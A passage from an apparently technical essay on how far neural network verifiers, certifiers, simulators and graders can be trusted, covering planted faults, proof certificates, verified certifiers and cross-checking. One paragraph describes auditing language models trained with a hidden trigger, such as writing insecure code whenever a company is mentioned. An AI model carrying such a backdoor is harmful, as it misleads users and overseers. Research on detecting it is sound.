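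### Puzzles with known answers

Every case in the SAT ReLU benchmark has an answer known in advance, whereas SoundnessBench has known answers only for its planted cases. SAT ReLU, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed to the competition, is based on logic formulas. A formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, and it is *satisfiable* if some choice of values makes every clause hold. For example, the clauses "A or B", "A or not B" and "not A or B" all hold if A and B are both true. If we add "not A or not B", no choice of values works and the formula is unsatisfiable.

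A network can compute whether the clauses hold. In a simplified version of the encoding, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and the first output for the four clauses is

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) − ReLU(B − A) − ReLU(A − B) − ReLU(A + B − 1).

Each ReLU term is 1 if its clause is broken and 0 if it holds, so y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause holds. But the verifier also checks inputs between 0 and 1. At A = B = 0.5, all four terms are 0 and y₁ is 1, although the formula is unsatisfiable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a way to exclude such inputs with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output sums this expression over all the variables, and an input counts only if the sum is 0.

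The property to prove is that no permitted input raises y₁ to 1. This holds for the four clauses but not for the first three alone, where A = B = 1 is a counterexample. To generate a satisfiable formula, the designers choose the variables' values first and then add random clauses that agree with them. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables.

In 2026, the tools α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright solved all 100, while another, SuperSimple, had 14 errors. The competition still judged these answers by comparing them across tools, as on every other benchmark, but Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using the known answers in future.

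SAT ReLU is a weaker test of soundness than it looks, because its counterexamples are not hidden. SobolBox, whose developer calls its answers unsound, found 49 of the 50 counterexamples and had no errors. NNV found all 50. Neither tool claimed any proofs, so these results are little evidence of whether their proofs are correct when they do claim them.

Success on these formulas also doesn't carry over to other networks. NeuralSAT found all 50 counterexamples in SAT ReLU, which by the 3/m rule suggests that it misses at most 6%. Yet on safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences, 86 of its 1,049 answers (8%) counted as errors. Some of these may be failed counterexamples rather than false proofs, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

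### Attacks, harness code and audits

An attack can also serve as a test tool, and a faulty one typically finds nothing. Anyone who already knew that a brightness of 0.4 fooled the one-input detector with the rounding step would have seen at once that the attack was broken. According to Zhou and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to identify weak attacks, and with them weak evaluations of defences, by planting adversarial examples and checking whether an attack found them. The planted examples didn't need to be hidden from strong attacks, because a good attack was supposed to find them. A check like this might have exposed the faulty evaluation of Sabre before publication.

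To test harness code, programmers can plant faults in the code itself. In *mutation testing*, they make a small change to a program and see whether any test fails, as Canedo did with 46 altered versions of a simulator. The carmaker could delete the line of its harness that records collisions, or make the final script count runs where the simulator crashed as clean, and then run the 60 planted encounters again. If the report still lists 60 failures, the planted set can't detect that bug. The set would reveal the deleted line immediately, but probably not the miscounted crashes, because no planted encounter makes the simulator crash. The team should add some that do.

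The same approach works for audits that look for hidden behaviour in language models. One team trains a model to do something unwanted under a particular condition, such as writing insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. The team then gives auditors this model and several ordinary ones without saying which is which. The share of planted behaviours that the auditors find estimates the detection rate. If each behaviour needs its own trained model, the number of planted behaviours, m, will tend to be small, and finding ten out of ten would give a lower bound of only 0.74 on the detection rate. False alarms are harder to count than in the braking tests, because an ordinary model may have a hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

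### When planted faults are too easy

The usual objection to all of these tests is that planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. People plant the failures they can think of, and they probably thought of the same ones when they wrote the tool. A language model deliberately trained to have one odd habit may also be easier to catch than a model that picked up a bad habit by accident.

To estimate how much this matters, suppose a share s of the detector's real failures are of kinds the team didn't plant, and the tooling misses all of them. If it catches at least 95% of the rest, the overall detection rate is at least 0.95 × (1 − s). The carmaker's bound is then 1.32 in 10,000 if s is 20%, and 2.1 in 10,000 if s is 50%. Planting 300 faults of the same kinds instead of 60 would hardly change these figures. The team would do better to plant new kinds of fault, although it can't determine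 s from any number of planted faults.

A set can also miss a whole class of systems. In 2026 ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported "proven" on all 200 vision-transformer problems in the competition, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have the better method, and no other tool produced a counterexample. But in 2023 Marabou also reported "proven" on every problem in this benchmark, and those proofs turned out to be unsound. The original SoundnessBench has 20 counterexamples planted in vision transformers, which would be a good test of ACT's results. But the 2026 competition version contains only a simple feedforward network and a residual network, and ACT has no results on it.

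Developers can also fit a tool to a public set, deliberately or not. After the repair to average pooling, a clean run on the old cases confirms the repair but is poor evidence about other bugs. Developers who know a set's answers can fit a tool to it more closely. Kaulen and colleagues reported that every SoundnessBench case in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have made a tool withhold the answer "proven" on those networks, whatever its proof code concluded.

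Keeping the set secret helps with this. The 2025 competition made participants choose their tools' settings before it published the final test cases. An assessor could go further and train new networks for each test. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their training with different random numbers, they got between 4 and 10 hidden counterexamples per run on one network and between 8 and 10 on another. Secrecy becomes less effective over time, though, because developers learn something from every result they receive. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the planted faults are real. The assessor can solve this by publishing the counterexamples after the test, so that anyone can replay them, and building a new set for the next one.

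Past incidents are a good source of faults that the team wouldn't have invented. *Defect-based testing* starts from a list of recurring defects and derives tests from each. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, apply it to the test data for a stop-sign detector and a network that finds railway tracks. They add cases aimed at one class of defect and check whether measured performance drops, as it should if the new cases are harder. The carmaker could do the same for its tooling by planting faults such as missing checks, stale settings and tests that never reach the intended situation. If the detection rate stays the same after it adds these faults, either the tooling handles them well or they are no harder than the old ones. However, incident records contain only faults that somebody noticed.

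Varying the difficulty would show where the tool starts to miss faults. The team could plant a detector that recognises the pedestrian half a second too late as well as one that never does, and include glancing contacts as well as full collisions. Verifiers soon time out as the cases get harder. Zhou and colleagues kept their networks small for this reason, but the verifiers still failed to settle most of the planted cases. The carmaker's detector is far larger, so the team could train small networks with the same types of layer and plant counterexamples in those. This would have exposed the average-pooling bug, but it would not reveal a bug that appears only in large networks.

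## Results that can be checked without trusting the tool

Tests with planted faults measure how often a tool goes wrong, but they can't confirm any particular answer. If a verifier reports "proven" for the carmaker's own detector, the team still has to trust the verifier's code, unless the verifier also records the steps of its proof in a form that another program can check.

Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network on the counterexample. A "proven" answer covers infinitely many inputs, so no number of runs can confirm it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers usually give no evidence for a "proven" answer, even though leading ones have about 20,000 lines of code and may contain bugs.

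The missing evidence is a *certificate*, a record that another program, the *proof checker*, can use to confirm the verifier's verdict. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) argues that using certificates is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's own code is correct.

### Adding up to a contradiction

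The verifier Marabou can write certificates based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*).

In the smallest case, someone claims that no number x satisfies both x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 (that is, x ≥ 2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no such x exists. We can check this without knowing how the person reached the claim.

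We often have to multiply the inequalities by positive numbers before the unknowns cancel. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some set of non-negative multipliers makes the sum a contradiction like this one. These multipliers are the certificate, and a checker only has to multiply, add and compare to verify it.

A ReLU network isn't linear, but it consists of linear pieces. The two-neuron network from earlier computed y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the team wanted a proof that y never exceeds 2.5. It is enough to show that no x gives y ≥ 2.5:

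- If x ≤ 0, then y = −2x, so y ≥ 2.5 means 2x ≤ −2.5. The edge of the region gives −x ≤ 1. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5.
- If x ≥ 0, then y = x, so y ≥ 2.5 means −x ≤ −2.5. The edge of the region gives x ≤ 1. The sum is 0 ≤ −1.5.

The certificate is a *proof tree* with one split, at x = 0, and two leaves, which hold the multipliers (1, 2) and (1, 1). The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x, that the inequalities come from the network, the property or the split, and that the weighted sum of the inequalities at each leaf is a contradiction.

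The faulty verifier with the missing swap reported "proven" for a limit of 1.5 m, which the network breaks. It could not have produced a valid certificate for this result. For x ≤ 0, the inequalities would be 2x ≤ −1.5 and −x ≤ 1, and the multipliers (1, 2) give 0 ≤ 0.5, which is true. No other multipliers would give a contradiction either, because x = −1 satisfies both inequalities.

Real networks need many more splits. Marabou usually splits on one neuron at a time, with one branch where the neuron outputs 0 and one where it passes its input on. If thirty neurons all needed splitting, the tree could have about a billion leaves. Marabou avoids some splits by computing tighter bounds during the search, but the certificate has to justify those bounds too. Isac and colleagues note that a method that always gave reasonably short proofs would settle a major open problem in computer science, and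 that such a method may not exist.

### What checking Marabou's proofs found

Isac and colleagues tested their certificates on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They checked four properties of each network, and Marabou reported "proven" on 113 of the 180 problems. Writing the certificates made Marabou 5.7% slower on average.

The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them, across 16 problems. The researchers passed those 77 to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds on each to confirm that the inequalities had no solution. Marabou's answers were therefore right, even though its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

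The experiment found no false proofs, so it doesn't show how well certificates expose them. The mode that writes certificates also supports only some of Marabou's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). The method needs functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, and Isac and colleagues left smooth curves such as tanh for later work. Yet Marabou's 29 false proofs on SoundnessBench all concerned a tanh network or vision transformers, which also contain smooth functions, so certificates of this kind would not have been available for those networks.

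The certificate also doesn't cover preprocessing, because Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts the certificate. If the missing swap were in the preprocessing code, the proof tree would start from the false bound that the second neuron never exceeds 0. That bound would imply that the output never exceeds 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the checker would accept the proof.

### Who checks the checker?

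Isac and colleagues' checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can have bugs and makes rounding errors. They proposed trusting it anyway, as is common with proof checkers. It does little more than traverse a tree and add up rows of numbers, and it never divides, which helps keep rounding errors small.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a replacement that doesn't require this trust. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and can find some of the steps itself. It calculates with exact numbers, so nothing gets rounded. The researchers proved in Imandra that whenever their checker accepts a tree, the constraints at the tree's root have no solution.

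The proof works up from the leaves. A solution at a leaf would make the weighted sum of the constraints zero or positive, but the checker has confirmed that the sum is negative, so there is no solution there. At a split, any solution must fall into one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the constraints above the split have none either.

Getting this certainty takes a lot of time. Desmartin and colleagues used two benchmarks with very small networks, of 137 and 32 ReLU neurons. Marabou took an average of 5.40 and 5.62 seconds per problem, and its own checker took 0.03 seconds or less. The Imandra checker took 24.64 and 26.72 seconds, more than four times as long as finding the proof. Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The researchers had left out certificates of 5 MB or more and switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts. Some other problems produced no certificate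 because Marabou solved them during preprocessing.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's certificates list only the splits, without multipliers. For each leaf, the checker rebuilds the constraints from the network file and runs the optimiser Gurobi to see whether they have a solution. Any verifier that splits on neurons can write such a list, and the researchers adapted two to do so. They tested the checker on 400 problems, including some with networks of several thousand neurons, and report that it was much faster than earlier checkers.

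The checker has 800 lines of Python, about a twenty-fifth the size of a leading verifier, but it depends on the solver Gurobi, and Duong and colleagues state that their argument for the checker's correctness assumes that Gurobi is correct. A wrong "infeasible" from Gurobi is one possible explanation for the false proofs that Marabou gave in the 2023 competition, and it could also make this checker accept a false proof. The researchers also examined the core of their Python code with CrossHair, a tool that explores the paths a program can take, but only to a limited depth.

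### Smaller certificates

Certificates with multipliers can fill a computer's memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that Marabou ran out of its 16 GB on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems when it had to write these certificates.

Much of a certificate is unnecessary. Marabou records every bound it derives, including bounds that no leaf uses, which can be removed. Some of the bounds that a leaf does use can be removed too. Suppose a leaf's sum is 0 ≤ −2 and one derived bound contributes 1 of the 2. Without that bound the sum is 0 ≤ −1, which is still a contradiction, so the certificate doesn't need the bound.

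The table shows the effect on three of the six benchmarks. An entry is one list of multipliers, and all figures are averages per problem.

| Benchmark | Entries before | Entries after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

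On the digit networks, the original certificates took 27 minutes to check, longer than the 21 minutes Marabou needed per problem. Shrinking them added about two minutes (10%) to Marabou's time per problem but saved about 21 minutes of checking. Removing only the unused bounds prevented every memory failure on ACAS Xu, although 29 problems then ran out of time. Marabou completed 107 certified proofs on that benchmark instead of 82.

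All of these networks are small. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each and the digit network has 1,750. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the certificate-writing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, and none is close to the size of a pedestrian detector.

One way to verify larger networks is to prove the property for a simplified network that allows every output the original can produce. Suppose two neurons always produce values between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3 and adds the results. Together they contribute between 2.0 and 2.5, so we can replace both neurons with that range. The simplified network also allows some outputs the original can't produce, but if it has no counterexample, neither does the original.

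A certificate for this method needs both a proof for the simplified network and a proof that the simplified network covers the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) worked out how to produce both by combining Marabou with the verifier CORA. They describe this as work in progress and expect the certificates to be smaller, but had not yet measured them.

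### A score of 98.42% that should have been below 14%

If a verification program is small enough, researchers can prove it correct instead of checking its answers one at a time. *Robustness certifiers* are good candidates. A certifier reports whether any change to a given input, up to a set size, could alter the network's answer. Researchers call a favourable result a certificate, but it contains no record for another program to check, so here it counts as a "robust" verdict.

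Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits gives "7" a score 3 points above its next choice, and this gap can change by at most 2 points for each unit of change in the image. A change of size 1.4 can then reduce the gap by at most 2.8 points, so the answer stays "7". The limit of 2 points per unit is a *Lipschitz constant*. The certifier calculates it by multiplying together a limit for each layer, so its result is reliable only if those limits are not too low. If a bug made the constant 0.001 instead of 2, changes of almost 3,000 units would look harmless.

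Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found such a bug in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. They took a digit-recognition network that had no special training for robustness and classified 98.45% of test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the network's outputs and true Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same. But the certifier mishandled small weights, and after enough halvings the constants it computed were far too low.

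The certifier reported a *verified robust accuracy* of 98.42%, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier declares robust. The allowed changes were up to 1.58 units, enough to turn two pixels from black to white. Tobler and colleagues then built adversarial examples within that limit for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the certifier had declared all 8,682 robust. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

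They also found that the certifier declared an answer robust against changes of any size if all the output scores were equal. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes the scores equal. Rounding could also reduce the Lipschitz constant of a network with very small weights to 0. Even without bugs, Leino and colleagues' method for estimating each layer's limit may give a value that is too low.

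A carmaker that trains its own detector is unlikely to end up with the halved weights by accident. But someone could publish or sell a network prepared this way, and a buyer who ran the certifier would also measure 98.42%.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against conditions the programmer states. Their condition was that the program reports "robust" only if no permitted change alters the answer. The certifier uses exact fractions and approaches each layer's limit from above, so stopping early gives a value that is too high, which is safe. Verifying a program usually takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, according to research they cite, so this approach would hardly be feasible for a full verifier.

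### Verified code and a network that rounds

The Dafny proof is about a network that calculates with real numbers. Tobler and colleagues pointed out this limitation, but it wasn't obvious that it mattered, because the certifier's Lipschitz constants are deliberately too high and that margin might have absorbed any rounding in the network.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that the margin isn't always enough. He searched for pairs of inputs within the permitted distance of each other that the rounded network classified differently, even though the verified certifier had declared the first input robust. On the three networks from the earlier study, he found such pairs only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter in practice. He found none at the usual distances when he searched using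 real test images and whole-number pixel values.

He then altered the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and having the output layer subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost perfectly, and the Lipschitz constants don't change. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.28 and subtracting it gives 0.25, while 0.29 becomes 0.3125. The alteration increased the effect of rounding on the networks' outputs about a million times, yet each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

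| Image set | Permitted change | Constant added | Refuted, normal training | Refuted, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1 million | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 3 million | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.141 | 4 million | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The last two columns count the "robust" verdicts that the search refuted, and the percentages are shares of all "robust" verdicts for that network. The real numbers may be higher because the search can miss cases. The Dafny proof is still correct for a network that doesn't round. The certifier doesn't measure how much a network rounds, so it can't distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones.

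Murray's certifier also accounts for the most that rounding can change the scores. In the example with a gap of 3 points and a possible loss of 2.8, it would not report "robust" if rounding could reduce the gap by another 0.3. It rejected every verdict that his search had refuted. On most of the networks, it rejected few correct verdicts. It rejected more for CIFAR-10, but extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them.

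The theory behind this accounts for the network's rounding, and Murray checked it in the theorem prover Rocq. But the certifier he ran in his experiments is a separate Python program that nobody has verified. Tobler and colleagues verified their code, but it ignores the network's rounding.

He also reports that he developed the Rocq proofs and the Python program with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT. This matters less for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step no matter who wrote it. A person still has to read the definitions, assumptions and final theorems to confirm that they mean what they should, and Murray did so. No program like Rocq checked the Python code.

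### What is left to trust

The *trusted base* of a verdict is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold but that nothing else checks. The table compares the approaches.

| Approach | No longer needs trust | Still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's answer alone | Nothing | All of Marabou |
| Certificate and C++ checker | The search for a proof | Preprocessing, the checker's code and its rounding |
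| Certificate and Imandra checker | The search, the checker's code and its rounding | Preprocessing, Imandra |
| List of splits and Python checker | The verifier that wrote the list | 800 lines of Python, Gurobi |
| Certifier verified in Dafny | The certifier's code and its rounding | Dafny, the assumption that the network doesn't round |
| Theory verified in Rocq | The assumption that the network doesn't round | An unverified Python program, Rocq, some assumed facts about matrices, a model of rounding |

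All six approaches also depend on the computer that runs them, the code that reads the input files, and the property itself. The Imandra theorem, for example, starts from a table of numbers that describes the network, so it doesn't cover the step from the ONNX file to that table. ONNX's loose definitions make that step hard to verify, but Cordeiro and colleagues mention a working group that has begun writing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

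Even the model of rounding depends on assumptions about hardware and settings. Murray assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest available number and keeps extremely small results, but some systems replace those results with 0. He extended his theory to cover such systems but hasn't checked the extension in Rocq.

A certificate can be valid even when it proves the wrong property. If a typo in the property file sets the minimum brightness to 1 and the maximum to −1, the input must satisfy −x ≤ −1 and x ≤ −1, which add up to 0 ≤ −2. This correctly proves that no counterexample exists, but only because no input satisfies both bounds. The mistake is easy to spot in the certificate, which uses no inequalities from the network. A checker could warn the user whenever that happens.

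The carmaker also wants to know more than whether the network has a given property. Komendantskaya splits a claim about a whole system into three proofs. The first shows that the network has some property. The second shows that this property still has the intended meaning once other code has converted the sensor readings into the network's inputs and its outputs into commands. The third shows that a car controlled this way is safe. The certificates described here cover only the first proof.

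Someone could verify Imandra with another theorem prover, but then we would have to trust that prover. However many proofs we add, we still rely on a processor to calculate correctly and a person to judge whether the theorem expresses what the engineers meant. Some doubt about the tooling, the q in the earlier formula, therefore always remains.

Checking is still worthwhile because the code that must be trusted is smaller and easier to examine. A few people can read 800 lines of code carefully, which is hardly possible with 20,000 lines that change every month. Many unrelated projects also use theorem provers such as Rocq, so a fault in one is more likely to be found than a fault in a verifier with a handful of users. And if a bug in Marabou's proof search produces a false proof, it will go unnoticed only if the checker also has a fault that makes it accept that proof.

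### Why a simulated drive has no certificate

Most of the carmaker's evidence comes from simulation, which produces no comparable certificate. A certificate can show whether a network has a property because the property is a mathematical statement about the network's weights, which are all in a file. Whether a simulated street at dusk looks enough like a real one also depends on what real streets look like, so it can't be calculated from the simulator's files.

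Even the narrower claim that the simulator calculated a run correctly is hard to check. A proof tree is useful because checking it can take much less work than finding it. The obvious way to check a simulated drive is to simulate the whole drive again, which takes as long as the first run. In CARLA, the second run may also end differently even if neither run contains an error.

The team can still make parts of the chain checkable. The harness could record the positions of the car and the pedestrian at every step, along with a digital fingerprint of the detector file it loaded. A short separate program could then use these records to check whether the car touched the pedestrian, whether each run reached the encounter and whether the harness loaded the right detector. It would catch the contact calculation that overlooks children, the 2,000 crashed runs that the script counted as clean and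 the use of last month's detector. It would not catch a pedestrian whose outline is too sharp at dusk, because the recorded positions would be the same.

Checking the statistics has a similar limit. A theorem prover could check the step from 30,000 clean runs to a bound of 1 in 10,000, but not whether the encounters were a random sample of the car's expected use. Some newer verifiers give probabilistic guarantees about networks, but Komendantskaya notes that these guarantees have no certificates yet. Producing certificates would require extensive libraries of formal probability theory.

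Most language model benchmarks lack certificates for a different reason. Whether a software fix is right depends on what the project's programmers wanted, which tests capture only in part. A benchmark that asks for mathematical proofs written for a prover such as Rocq would be an exception. The grader could check any answer without an answer key, though somebody would still have to confirm that the formal version of each problem matches the original.

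## What a second, independent tool adds

A simulated drive has no certificate, but the carmaker's engineers can run the same encounters in a second simulator, compare the verdicts, and investigate every disagreement. This is called *cross-checking*. A disagreement can reveal a fault even when nobody knows the right answer. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both tools may be wrong in the same way.

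### Settling a disagreement

Disagreements between neural network verifiers are unusually easy to investigate, because anyone can replay the counterexample behind a "violated" answer. Elsaleh and Katz (2023), in *DelBugV*, built a debugging tool on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the claimed counterexample. If the input breaks the property, the verifier that reported "proven" is faulty. If it doesn't, the verifier that reported "violated" is faulty.
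2. Treat the other verifier as the reference.
3. Make the network smaller while keeping its output on the counterexample roughly the same.
4. Run both verifiers on the smaller network. Keep the change if they still disagree, and otherwise try a different one.
5. Stop when no further change works or time runs out.

The two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x), shows why shrinking helps. The verifier with the missing swap reported that y never exceeds 1.5, but a correct verifier would return the counterexample x = −1, where y is 2. DelBugV's main simplification replaces each ReLU with what it does at the counterexample. At x = −1, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second passes its input on, so the network becomes y = −2x. The faulty verifier still reports "proven" because it multiplies both ends of the range by −2 without swapping them. That is the only multiplication left, so the programmer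 knows where to look.

Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on 13 disagreements among four verifiers from the 2021 verification competition. It removed 96.8% of the neurons on average and cut one network from 1,306 neurons to 11. Eleven of the 13 networks started with only 310 neurons each.

The procedure can go wrong if a change to the network makes the faulty verifier answer correctly but triggers a different bug in the reference verifier. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference verifiers that have to agree. A failed counterexample also doesn't show that the other verifier's proof is correct, because some other input that neither verifier found may violate the property.

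Simulators are harder to compare. If one reports a collision and the other doesn't, engineers can't calculate which is right, so they have to study the recordings or repeat the encounter on a test track. Many disagreements will be harmless, since even two runs of the same scenario in CARLA can end differently. The team would therefore need to run each disputed encounter several times in both simulators and compare how often the car hits the pedestrian.

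### When no other tool objects

When tools disagree, the verification competition requires the one that claims a violation to prove it, as Kaulen and colleagues explain. This rule is sensible for scoring because a counterexample is easy to check, unlike most proofs, but it means the competition still accepts many false proofs.

A false proof earns full points if each of the other tools times out, also reports "proven", or gives a counterexample that fails on replay. Marabou's false proofs on vision transformers counted as correct in the 2023 scoring because no other tool refuted them.

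The carmaker needs a stricter rule than the competition's. If its main verifier returns "proven" and the second returns "unknown", the proof has not been cross-checked, and the team should record it as unconfirmed. If both return "proven", the value of their agreement depends on how likely they are to make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose two teams each build a tool to detect failures, without any contact. Let m(x) be the probability that a tool built in this way misses failure x. For that one failure, the probability that both tools miss it is m(x) × m(x). For a failure drawn at random, it is the average of m(x)² over all failures, which is

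(average of m(x))² + variance of m(x).

Multiplying the teams' average miss rates gives only the first term. The variance measures how much m(x) differs between failures. It is never negative, so the product is too low unless every failure is equally hard to detect.

In all four rows of the table, each tool misses 1% of failures on average.

| What each tool misses | Both miss a random failure | Second tool misses what the first missed |
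|---|---|---|
| Any failure, with probability 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| The hardest 10% of failures, with probability 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| The hardest 2%, with probability 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| The hardest 1%, every time | 1% | 100% |

In the last row, m(x) is 1 for one failure in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so the average of m(x)² is 0.01, the same as the average of m(x). The second tool adds nothing, even though each tool catches 99% of failures and the teams never spoke to each other.

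Eckhardt and Lee introduced this model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for programs that fail rather than tools that miss failures. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that practically never occur.

Their formula also covers programs that vote. Suppose three graders each have an 80% chance of missing a subtle failure. A majority vote misses it if at least two graders do, which has a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90. So the vote is worse than a single grader on the failures that are hardest to detect. If the team instead investigates every failure that any grader reports, the probability of missing this one falls to 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. The team will have more false alarms to investigate, but a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure.

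The same reasoning applies to faults that void every run. In the earlier calculation, two independent doubts of 1% gave a q of 0.0001 and a total risk of at most 0.0002. But if each of the carmaker's two simulators has a 1% chance of such a fault, and the second has one in 10% of the cases where the first does, q is 0.001 and the bound is 0.0011, more than five times as high.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

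In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the answer that most of the versions give. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Some proponents also wanted to test the versions by comparing their outputs, without independently checking whether the outputs were right.

The best-known test of this hope is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities, and each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through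 several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, or about 1%. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

In one shared mistake, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They checked for 0° but forgot that the angle can also be 180°. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

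The experiment drew fierce criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections nearly five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

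Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure rates needed to test for independence. They had also given their programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used methods close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as theirs, and one of their critics had taken part in it.

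The reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a system of three failed on about 40. Multiplying the failure rates as if the programs failed independently would have given about one.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. Their factor of ten is not a sound estimate for a pair of driving simulators, which are far larger than the students' programs. The experiment does show that having programmers work separately is not enough to justify multiplying their programs' failure probabilities.

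The carmaker could measure directly how often both simulators miss the same failure by running planted failures through both and counting the joint misses. To show with 95% confidence that this happens for fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures, it would have to plant about 30,000 failures and find no joint misses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that need extremely low failure rates.

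The question is topical again because language models have made programs much easier to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. A carmaker could generate another grader this way in an afternoon. But if the same model wrote both graders, they in effect have the same author and may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

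### Two verifiers, one library

The false proofs for networks with average pooling are an example of a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or difficulty makes two supposedly separate checks fail together. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different universities and search for proofs in different ways, but both used the faulty pooling code from the auto_LiRPA library.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, both verifiers gave false proofs for exactly the same 10 cases when they split the problem by neuron. A team that cross-checked one against the other would have seen perfect agreement. This is a real example of the last row of the table above, at least for networks of this type.

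α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came first and second in the 2025 competition, so a carmaker that wanted to cross-check results with the two best tools would have picked them. A weaker verifier with its own code for computing ranges might have been a better second tool. Marabou, for example, gave no false proofs on the average-pooling networks and found some of the planted counterexamples.

Tools share much more than libraries. In the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected, the competing teams mention several common components. Simulators and graders have their own shared components.

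| Shared part | Example | Fault that a cross-check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use Gurobi | A wrong "infeasible" |
| Programming environment | CORA and NNV both need MATLAB | An error in a built-in function |
| Input files | All verifiers read the same ONNX and VNN-LIB files | A minimum brightness above the maximum |
| Replay software | The competition checks every counterexample with onnxruntime | A real counterexample that fails on replay |
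| Reference data | Two graders use one answer key | A wrong answer in the key |
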